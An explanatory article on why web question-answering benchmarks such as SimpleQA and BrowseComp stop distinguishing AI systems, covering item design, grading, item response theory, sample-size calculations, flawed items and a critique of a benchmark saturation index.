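# Why web question-answering benchmarks stop separating AI systems, and how harder ones are designed

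## How web question-answering benchmarks work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks whose answers the builders already know. Developers run a system on the whole set and publish the share it gets right, so outsiders can compare systems by a single number. Web question-answering benchmarks consist of questions that a patient reader could answer from public web pages, such as who received an award in a given year, how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial, or what a carmaker earns on each vehicle. Some test whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has retained such facts from its training. Others give the model a search engine and test whether it can find the facts.

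These tests tend to be useful for only a short time. Most systems do badly on a new test, but a year or two later several score around 90%, within a point or two of each other. Researchers call this saturation. The leading systems score near the top of the scale, and the test has lost its discriminative power, the ability to separate better systems from worse ones more reliably than chance variation would.

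### One question, from writer to score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. The paper illustrates SimpleQA's grading with the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. This is a single-fact question, meaning it has one short, checkable answer that a reader can find on one page. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an *item*.

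The writer of such an item has to rule out every other defensible answer. The question here needs the word "open-play" because the match went to a penalty shootout in which other Dutch players also scored. In a similar example from Wei and colleagues, the question of where Barack and Michelle Obama met could fairly be answered with "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so the writer had to ask which city or which company. The answer also has to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season. A second annotator then answered each SimpleQA question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and the builders kept the item only if the two answers agreed. The agreed answer is the *reference answer*, the one the builders hold to be correct.

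OpenAI tested its own models on SimpleQA without browsing (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). This is *closed-book* testing, in which the model answers from memory, with no search or other tools. Such a test measures what *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls parametric knowledge, named after a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that has not retained the match result can only guess or decline to answer.

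A *search agent* is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and chooses its next step until it answers. For the Weghorst question, it might search for the match, open a report, find Weghorst's name beside both Dutch goals, then answer. Harder questions can take hundreds of steps.

A model cannot open a web page by itself. It depends on a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave every model the same three tools, for searching, reading web pages and reading PDFs, with a limit of 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task. It also switched off the search functions that came with the host software. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) varied the harness, testing models with each provider's built-in search, with a shared commercial search service, and inside a framework that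 divides the work among several agents.

A published score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can have a large effect. The software vendor Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard for BrowseComp, OpenAI's 2025 test of hard-to-find facts. It lists the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, at 78.6% with one method of managing the text that the model keeps in view and at 69.0% with a simpler one.

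Once the system has answered, a *grader* compares its answer with the reference answer. SimpleQA's grader is itself a language model, which OpenAI prompted to choose among three verdicts. For the Weghorst question they fall out like this:

| Response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Gives the reference answer in full |
| Weghorst, with the minutes of both goals | Correct | The added detail contradicts nothing |
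| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Incorrect | The extra name contradicts the reference answer |
| Weghorst, with an unsure guess that van Dijk scored too | Incorrect | Hedging does not cancel the contradiction |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Not attempted | Neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer |

The headline score is an average over items. If a benchmark has N items, and xᵢ is 1 when the system gets item i right and 0 otherwise, then

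score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered 38.2% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly. This score counts a wrong answer and an "I don't know" equally, as zero, so it doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, which matters to users. GPT-4o declined only 1.0% of the questions and got 60.8% wrong, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0% and got 36.1% wrong.

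### Why builders prefer short answers

Nearly all of these benchmarks ask for a name, a date, a number or a short list, mostly because short answers are easier to grade. Wei and colleagues note that long responses can contain dozens of factual claims, each of which would need checking. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, describes the drawbacks of using human or model graders instead. Human grading becomes less practical as outputs get longer or demand rarer skills. Model grading normally relies on a stronger model than the one being tested, and none exists when that model is the strongest available. Model graders also have biases, such as preferring whichever option comes first.

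Short answers avoid most of this trouble. GAIA's grader is a simple program that checks for a near-exact match, and the instructions specify how answers must be written (no commas in numbers, no abbreviations). SimpleQA needs a model as grader to allow for differences in phrasing, but the grading is easy. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two. Aji and colleagues let each model grade its own answers, which would be hard to defend for essays, but overall scores changed by at most 0.80 percentage points when they tried other judges.

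A short answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Mialon and colleagues compare their tasks to proof of work, a scheme in which a computer must solve a laborious problem whose solution anyone can check immediately. One German question in HyperBrowseComp starts from a YouTube video about a truck-driving game. The agent has to find the moment when the YouTuber comments on a speed-limit sign, identify the real street the game copies, notice the bank a few meters back, and look up which of that bank's divisions had the second-highest operating profit in its 2010 remuneration report. The grader only has to check whether the agent named the right division.

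OpenAI left open whether a model that gives correct short answers also writes correct long ones, and later evidence is discouraging. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used 600 queries to test 16 models on the same factual questions, asked alone and as part of a more complex request. The answers disagreed systematically. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when that was the whole question, then get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also made the next more likely. A high score on short questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate in the longer reports many people want.

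A final answer alone also doesn't show how the system reached it. Some answers can be guessed, and Aji and colleagues mention the case of a model naming the right Indonesian city by luck. Questions that only require finding an answer don't test work that continues after the facts are found. For example, Xie and colleagues describe a financial analyst comparing chip vendors, who reads filings and earnings transcripts, reconciles conflicting figures, and calculates a final number through several layers of arithmetic and assumptions.

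### The kinds of test

The oldest tests that researchers still cite as predecessors come from before chatbots. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, such as which 1961 commando film drew on the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). The researchers collected supporting pages and gave them to the system, so the original test measured reading, not searching. Their two baseline programs scored 23% and 40%. A human annotator scored about 80% and missed the rest largely because about a fifth of the questions came with documents that lacked the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used real, anonymized Google queries instead of quiz questions. An annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked the passage and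 the short answer, if the page had them. By 2024 OpenAI described both tests as saturated. Joshi and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that the best models often came close to human performance on a new reading dataset within months or a year.

Later benchmarks are difficult in different ways. GAIA, from November 2023, has 466 tasks that chain several steps together, such as browsing, reading a spreadsheet and calculating; people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. SimpleQA, from October 2024, again tests single facts, but ones that the models of the day tended to get wrong from memory. BrowseComp, from April 2025, also has short answers, but they are hard to find. The most recent kind requires whole tables of results calculated from many sources. Each task in DEEPWEB-BENCH, from May 2026, is a grid of 64 cells, most of which require computation or judgment as well as lookup, and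 the best of nine models scored 33.37%. People who call these kinds generations, as some do, are ordering them by task rather than date, since GAIA came out eleven months before SimpleQA. Xie and colleagues place both in the earliest wave of web tests.

### What bunched scores cost

In April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of BrowseComp's questions, according to Steel.dev. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91.5%. Comparing these two scores somewhat exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent for long searches, already answered 51.5% in April 2025. Measured from Deep Research's score, the benchmark still went from half solved to nearly solved in less than a year and a half.

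The top scores are now very close. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra at 91.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. For comparison, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, measured Opus 5 at 89.0% with an outside search provider, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. The harness, the software setup a model runs in, can change a score by more than the gaps between these models. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% when four agents work in parallel. It lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone, which is below Astra's score, and at 93.3% as a team of agents, which is above it.

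The leading systems may be about equally good, but harder web tests still produce low scores and visible differences. Some support for equal ability comes from a public ranking, not specific to web search, in which people vote between pairs of responses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the top four companies within 22 points of each other on the ranking's chess-style scale in March 2026. A 22-point gap would give the leader about 53% of the votes against the fourth. On web search, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 85.9% on BrowseComp but 25.5% on HyperBrowseComp, six points behind Google's own Gemini 3.7 Flash. A score near 90% on BrowseComp therefore doesn't show that a model has mastered web search in general.

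Developers use these scores to advertise their models and to guide their own work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that calling a model "state of the art" is almost always a claim about a benchmark. OpenAI calls Astra's browsing state of the art, and Astra leads Opus 5 by 0.7 points on BrowseComp. A margin that small also makes it hard for engineers to tell whether their last change to a model or harness helped. The hosts of the official GAIA leaderboard have already closed the half that used the public questions, calling it "no longer informative."

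When models have nearly identical benchmark scores, buyers cannot tell from those scores whether a more expensive model is worth the extra money. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 91.2% on BrowseComp. Astra scores 0.3 points higher, but its listed price per unit of text is more than three times as high. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) adds that benchmarks inform policy and regulation as well as deployment decisions, and that near-identical scores give little help in choosing among models.

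Safety evaluators have a different problem, because some of their arguments rely on comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). That judgment is about general capability rather than web search specifically, but any such comparison needs tests that can still rank strong models. When two models score near the maximum, the newer one may be considerably stronger without the test showing it.

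## When a question separates two systems

A benchmark can rank two systems only by the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. A question's discriminative power is how much more likely a stronger system is to get it right than a weaker one. A whole test has discriminative power when the gap between two systems' scores is large compared with the gap that luck alone could produce.

### One item

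Psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities with tests, has a standard way to make this exact, called item response theory. It treats each answer as partly a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the test taker and the item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied a common version, the two-parameter logistic model, to language models. The probability P that a system gets an item right is

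P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 0.5, so the system has an even chance of getting the item right. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes that level. Researchers estimate all three together from a table of which systems got which items right.

The scale's unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. For an item with a = 1, an extra half logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 1.65. This raises a system's chance of success from 50% (even odds) to 62%, but from 97% (odds of about 32 to 1) to only 98.2% (about 53 to 1). The same advantage in ability therefore raises the score about a tenth as much at 97% as at 50%.

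A higher discrimination widens the gap. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes one item with a discrimination of about 2.45. On that item, the same half logit would raise a system's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 77%.

An item's *information* measures how precisely one answer to it locates a system's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P).

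This is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25a². At P = 0.98 it is 0.98 × 0.02 × a², or about 0.02a², so about 13 questions that a system gets right 98% of the time match one that it gets right half the time. The same is true of questions that a system gets right 2% of the time.

Information therefore depends on who is taking the test. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model gaining ability during training, the most informative items in one benchmark shifted from very easy ones to very difficult ones. An item can separate this year's models well and next year's hardly at all, though nobody has changed a word of it. (Adaptive tests exploit this by choosing each question to suit the system's estimated ability.)

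### A whole test

Most developers publish the share of correct answers, not an estimate of θ, so the practical measure of chance variation is the standard error of that share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that its builders might have written. A system that scores p on n questions then has

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

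GPT-4o's 38.2% on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions has a standard error of 0.74 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 36.8% to 39.6%. For the difference between systems A and B, the two errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), two equally good systems will differ by more than one standard error 32% of the time and by more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. The usual 95% confidence level therefore requires a z-score of at least 1.96.

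Take two systems half a logit apart, and a test whose items all have a = 1 and the same medium difficulty. The weaker system scores 50% and the stronger 62.2%. Each question adds variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250 for the weaker system and 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235 for the stronger, or 0.485 together. The gap of 0.1225 reaches 1.96 standard errors when

n = 1.96² × 0.485 / 0.1225² ≈ 125.

Now give the same systems an easy test, on which they score 97% and 98.2%. The combined variance per question falls to 0.0472, which helps, but the gap falls to 0.01159:

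n = 1.96² × 0.0472 / 0.01159² ≈ 1,350.

The variance on the easy test is about a tenth of that on the harder one, but the squared gap between the two systems is less than a hundredth as large, so the easy test needs about eleven times as many questions to separate them.

These figures are minimums. With 125 or 1,350 questions, the expected gap only just reaches the threshold, so the test would detect the better system about half the time. Miller's formula for planning a test adds a margin to raise that chance, and raising it to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

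| | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker system's score | 50% | 97% |
| Stronger system's score | 62.2% | 98.2% |
| Questions for the expected gap to reach 95% confidence | about 125 | about 1,350 |
| Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it | about 254 | about 2,760 |

Evaluators often need fewer questions, because both systems are usually tested on the same questions and tend to struggle with the same ones. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which analyzes the difference between the systems' results on each item. Its standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two systems' results. Pairing gains nothing in the example above, where every item is equally difficult and r is zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the minimums would drop by about half, to roughly 62 and 690 questions. However, a paired comparison requires every system's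 result on every item, which a table of total scores doesn't provide.

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp by 91.5% to 90.8%. By the same calculation, confirming that lead would take about 12,600 questions, nearly three times as many as SimpleQA has. Comparing the two systems' results question by question, with a correlation of 0.5, would still take about 6,300.

A test can also be less precise than its length suggests when its questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The 64-cell grids of DEEPWEB-BENCH raise the same concern, since one misread source could cause errors in several cells. Comparing many systems also makes a false winner more likely. Six equally good models form 15 pairs, and at the 5% level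 an average of 0.75 of those pairs will show a false winner. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to larger groups of models and argues that ranking claims must account for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons.

Running each question several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but not from the choice of questions. If the model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second run cuts the variance of its score by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

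### Items that break the pattern

A question that every system fails cannot show which of them is better. Adding such questions can make a benchmark look harder, but it lowers every score without changing which system leads. Analysts therefore usually drop them before fitting a statistical model. The questions may become useful if a later system solves some and not others. Until then, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, a fitted model gives them all the same maximum difficulty, so its estimates don't distinguish a slightly harder question from a nearly impossible one.

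Some questions that every system fails will never separate systems, because the questions themselves are faulty. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on 20,986 items, which were either multiple-choice questions or choices between candidate responses. Every generative model disagreed with the reference answer on 27 items. After inspecting these by hand, they judged 22 to be mislabeled and five to be matters of taste, so none was simply too hard. In one, the task was to program a sorting algorithm, and the response labeled as better was a single sentence with no code. The proportion may differ in web search, where every agent can fail because the right page is hard to find, but universal failure is still a reason to check the reference answer.

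An item that weaker systems get right more often than stronger ones causes more trouble. Its curve slopes down, as if *a* were negative. The information formula squares *a*, so it gives such an item the same value as a good one, and an analyst who knew about the slope could learn from it. But when a benchmark just counts correct answers, each such item reduces the stronger system's lead. If one item in ten on the medium test above worked in reverse, the gap would shrink from 12.2 points to 9.8, and the minimum number of questions would rise from 125 to about 195.

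Wrong reference answers are a common cause. One math question in Land and Bikel's data asks how many apples two neighbors eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The reference answer is 150. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options, so multiplying correctly doesn't help. A faulty grader can have the same effect. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

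Both groups used this pattern to find bad items. Truong and colleagues showed that if a total score captures everything relevant about a system's ability, results on any two items should correlate positively. In each of nine benchmarks, they flagged the 50 items that most violated this expectation. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of a benchmark's flagged items.

Land and Bikel added two parameters to the logistic model, a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for the success rate of an arbitrarily strong system. They then tested whether a ceiling of 1 or 0 better fit the results for each item. Of the 200 items that most favored a ceiling of 0, 95% were mislabeled, though another language model, GPT-5.4, did most of the judging. Simply ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the reference answer did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

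A falling curve doesn't prove that the reference answer is wrong. Six of the items that Land and Bikel's method flagged came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked carefully. They were probably flagged because weaker models chose almost at random and were sometimes right, while stronger models chose the same plausible wrong answer. The results alone don't show whether a question has a tempting wrong option or an incorrect reference answer, so someone has to read it.

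A test made of one narrow kind of item can pass every statistical check and still mislead. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 5,761 reasoning questions. Phi answered 3,253 correctly and DeepSeek 3,239, a difference well within chance, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. On 250 questions about the order of adjectives, Phi scored 92.0% and DeepSeek 56.0%. On 250 about geometric shapes, Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. Each gap is more than eight standard errors, so a test using only one of these sets would show a clear winner, but which model won would depend on the set chosen.

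A reader may also be unable to tell that a test is narrow. Another model in the same data got all 122 "Yes" questions in one task right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. A test that happened to contain only the "Yes" questions would have given it full marks. High discriminative power means that a test reliably separates systems on whatever its items have in common, which may not be the ability its name suggests.

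### Objections to the model

Psychologists designed item response theory for exams with thousands of candidates. AI benchmarks have many items and few test takers, which makes the estimates unstable. If all the stronger models answer an item correctly and all the weaker ones get it wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the slope parameter a grows without limit.

The standard remedy is to regularize the fit by adding mild assumptions about which values are plausible. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested this on up to 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They split the models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, and measured how much of that discrimination reappeared in the other half. On one benchmark, 28% reappeared without regularization and 68% with it; on another, 38% and 76%.

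Estimates of each item's discrimination are unreliable when few systems are tested. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models, but the classical recommendation is at least 200. Regularizing the discriminations kept them in a sensible range, but the other parameters became unstable and the fit never settled. A simpler statistical model that gives every item the same discrimination did work. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to seven, the share of real errors among the top 100 flagged items fell from 98% to 71%, below the 75% that a simple count of disagreements achieved. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. The DEEPWEB-BENCH paper tested nine models, and with so few, paired comparisons of scores are safer than estimates of each item's discrimination.

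*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running the same model again doesn't add a test taker. The paper gets more information from each model by recording the probability it assigns to the correct option, instead of just whether its answer is right or wrong. This suits multiple-choice tests, but a search agent that writes out a name after dozens of steps produces no comparable number.

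Models from the same family also tend to perform similarly, so a panel can contain fewer independent models than its size suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) started with 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found only 50 distinct combinations of base family and size. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tested 13 models from four families on programming tasks, about 76% of the variance in ability lay between families. Shuffling the family labels at random reduced that share to about 25%. *OpenGameEval* accounts for this by including family in its statistical model, and Land and Bikel left out models whose results were nearly identical.

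Researchers disagree about how much the resemblance matters. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* presents it as harmless for estimating item parameters, given a thousand models. Truong and colleagues found that their method caught more bad items as they drew models from more organizations, which suggests that variety helps. But they tested at most 90 models, and adding organizations also added models.

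The most fundamental objection is that the model gives each system a single number, θ, so a system with a higher θ must have a better chance on every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance in models' results across eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Safety tests may be an extreme case, because refusing harmful requests tends to conflict with answering harmless ones. On ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests, Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several dimensions than with one. But even a single factor that fits well may not be the ability an evaluator has in mind. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size, and proposes a statistical model that estimates size and capabilities separately.

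Luo and colleagues kept the single ability, θ, and added an interaction between models and items. Their method places every model and item on a map, and a model is less likely to get an item right the farther it is from that item. Two models with the same θ can then do well on different items. In all ten trials with a sample of 100 models, adding the interaction improved predictions of answers that the researchers had held back.

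Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each AI model gained or lost from a tendency to do better when the correct answer was, say, "Yes" or option A. Leaving that tendency out of the score moved Phi from 396th to 814th among 1,348 AI models and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The richer model therefore doesn't determine which AI model is best, because an evaluator still has to decide whether the tendency belongs in the score, based on what the test is for.

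## What saturation means and how it is measured

Researchers may call a benchmark saturated because the best systems score as well as people, because those systems score close to 100%, or because its scores no longer distinguish between systems. These conditions often occur together.

Human performance is an unreliable standard for saturation because it depends on who took the test and under what conditions. TriviaQA's human score of about 80% was low mostly because some documents lacked the answer, so a model that remembers the answer can beat it. Two models scoring 82% and 92% would both be above human level, but a test of ordinary length would still rank them easily. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language-model benchmarks led by Mubashara Akhtar and Anka Reuel, avoids the human standard partly for this reason. Many benchmarks also have no human baseline, or an inconsistent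 one.

Closeness to 100% can be a misleading sign of whether a test can still rank systems. On LiveBench, a general test whose builders regularly update the questions, the top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.09 percentage points of each other, so the test could barely rank them. But two systems scoring 97% and 98.2% on a test as long as SimpleQA would be easy to rank, because their scores would be about 3.5 standard errors apart.

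### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is approaching the benchmark's *ceiling*. The ceiling is the highest score a fully competent system could get, given errors in the reference answers and the grader, so it can be well below 100%. If the top models' scores are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated instead.

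Unlike a saturated benchmark, which has little left to measure, a stagnated one may start separating systems again. The conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark whose stagnation ended after a breakthrough in how models work. Stagnation can also have other causes, such as noisy scoring or questions that don't reveal the differences between current models.

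Few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of their ceiling, so it is often hard to tell which of the two has happened. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. Part of the remaining gap to a perfect score was therefore impossible to close, but someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that the models had stopped improving.

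In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) reanalyzed data from the 60-benchmark study and found the top models tightly bunched well below full marks on Natural Questions and on QuAC, a test of questions asked in conversation. Majumdar reads this as a sign of a low ceiling, because ambiguous questions leave out information that determines the answer. But the models could also have shared a weakness that later models will overcome. In Majumdar's own theory, factual question answering is among the tasks where retrieving more information could, in principle, close the whole gap.

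### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* introduces a saturation index between 0 and 1 that measures how close the leading models' scores are to each other. It uses only the number of questions, n, and the five highest scores on a leaderboard, from s₁ (the best) to s₅.

The calculation starts by replacing n with a smaller effective sample size:

n_eff = n^0.5.

It then uses the usual standard error of the difference between two scores, with n_eff in place of n:

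SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff).

Dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by this error gives the normalized range, R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

The index is then

S = exp(−R²).

If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the scores spread out, the index falls toward 0. The researchers call values of at least 0.9 very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

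Their example is MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2%, and the fifth-best model scored 98.2%. The effective sample size is √500, or about 22.4, which gives

SE = √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4) ≈ 0.034,

R = 0.010 / 0.034 ≈ 0.30,

S = exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92.

MATH-500 therefore counts as very highly saturated, which fits the scores. But taking the square root has a large effect, because 500 questions then count as only 22. The researchers chose it as a compromise between using the full n and ignoring test length, so that length would not dominate the result. Some good reasons exist for using a number smaller than n, such as questions that come in related groups, but they don't justify the square root in particular.

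### What the index gives for BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page, which collects published scores, lists developer-reported results of 92.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 91.9% for Meituan's LongCat-2.5 and 91.2% for Kimi K3. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports 91.5% for Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. The highest and lowest of these five scores are 1.3 points apart.

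Taking the square root of the 1,266 questions gives an effective sample size of about 35.6. The standard error is 6.6 points, R is 0.20 and the index is 0.96, which is very high saturation. With the same scores but all 1,266 questions as the sample size, the standard error is 1.1 points, R is 1.17 and the index is 0.25, which is low saturation.

The table shows the same comparison for the five benchmarks that *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* uses as examples: MATH-500, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench (programming), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions).

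| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth (points) | R with √n | Index with √n | R with n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | under 0.001 |
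| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | under 0.001 |

Neither version of the index is a reliable way to judge whether a benchmark is saturated. The square root makes it too hard to show that two models differ. In the study, two models count as statistically alike if their scores differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. With the square root, a model would have to score about 17 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on BrowseComp to count as different. Even the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam would count as alike, although the study describes that benchmark as separating models strongly.

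Using the full n corrects the standard error but makes the index's labels misleading. If five equally good models take a test and their errors are independent, chance alone would put the best and worst about 1.6 standard errors apart on average. An R of 1.6 gives an index of about 0.07, which would be labeled "low saturation" even though the models are equally good.

It is simpler to calculate R with the full n and compare it with 1.96. On BrowseComp, R is 1.17, so the benchmark doesn't reliably separate the best of these five models from the fifth. On LiveCodeBench, R is 2.88, so the benchmark probably still separated its first and fifth models, despite an official index of 0.77. This check is approximate, since a paired comparison could detect smaller differences.

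The index also depends on which scores are used. LLM Reference doesn't list Astra or Opus 5, and the fifth-highest score on its list is 86.6%, for DeepReinforce's Ornith-1.5-397B. With scores from that list alone, the index using the square root of n falls from 0.96 to 0.57, or from very high to moderate saturation. With the full n, it is practically zero. The models also ran under different conditions. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% with a setup that compressed earlier text when it grew too long, and 90.4% without any such management. That 0.8-point difference is more than half of the gap between the best and fifth-best models.

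*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* tests how much the choices behind its index matter. Using the full n instead of its square root left only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. Most of the benchmarks that moved went to a neighboring category, and the overall ranking changed little, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in both cases. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

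The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The definition requires scores near the ceiling, but the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so every benchmark meets that condition automatically. LiveBench, at about 79%, gets a higher index than MATH-500, at 99%, partly because the standard error is larger for scores nearer 50%, so the same gap counts for less there. BrowseComp's top scores look close to the ceiling, but confirming that requires a separate estimate of how many of its questions a perfect system could get right.

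### The study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* draws most of its benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Those benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports and meet other conditions, such as having usable leaderboard data. The researchers then added some others to fill gaps. The list includes SimpleQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions but not GAIA or BrowseComp, so the paper's findings are only indirect evidence about tests that require long web searches.

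Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. Majumdar places SimpleQA among the question-answering tests with high top scores but less saturation.

The researchers also tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster:

| Hypothesis | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference |
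| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert-written tests did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age; synthetic tests were too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
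| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Older tests were somewhat more saturated; use had no clear effect once age was taken into account |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

When the researchers put these and other properties into a single statistical model, a test's age and number of questions predicted the index most consistently. Older tests tended to have a higher index, and longer tests a lower one.

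The result for test length is partly built into the index, because R² grows with the square root of n when the scores stay the same. A version of MATH-500 with 50,000 questions and the same scores would have an index of 0.42 instead of 0.92. Longer tests do separate models better, but that follows from sampling statistics, and the study adds little independent evidence for it.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is weak. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. If each group contained 20 benchmarks, a difference that size would be less than one standard error. The researchers suggest that developers gradually tune their models to benchmarks that don't change. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

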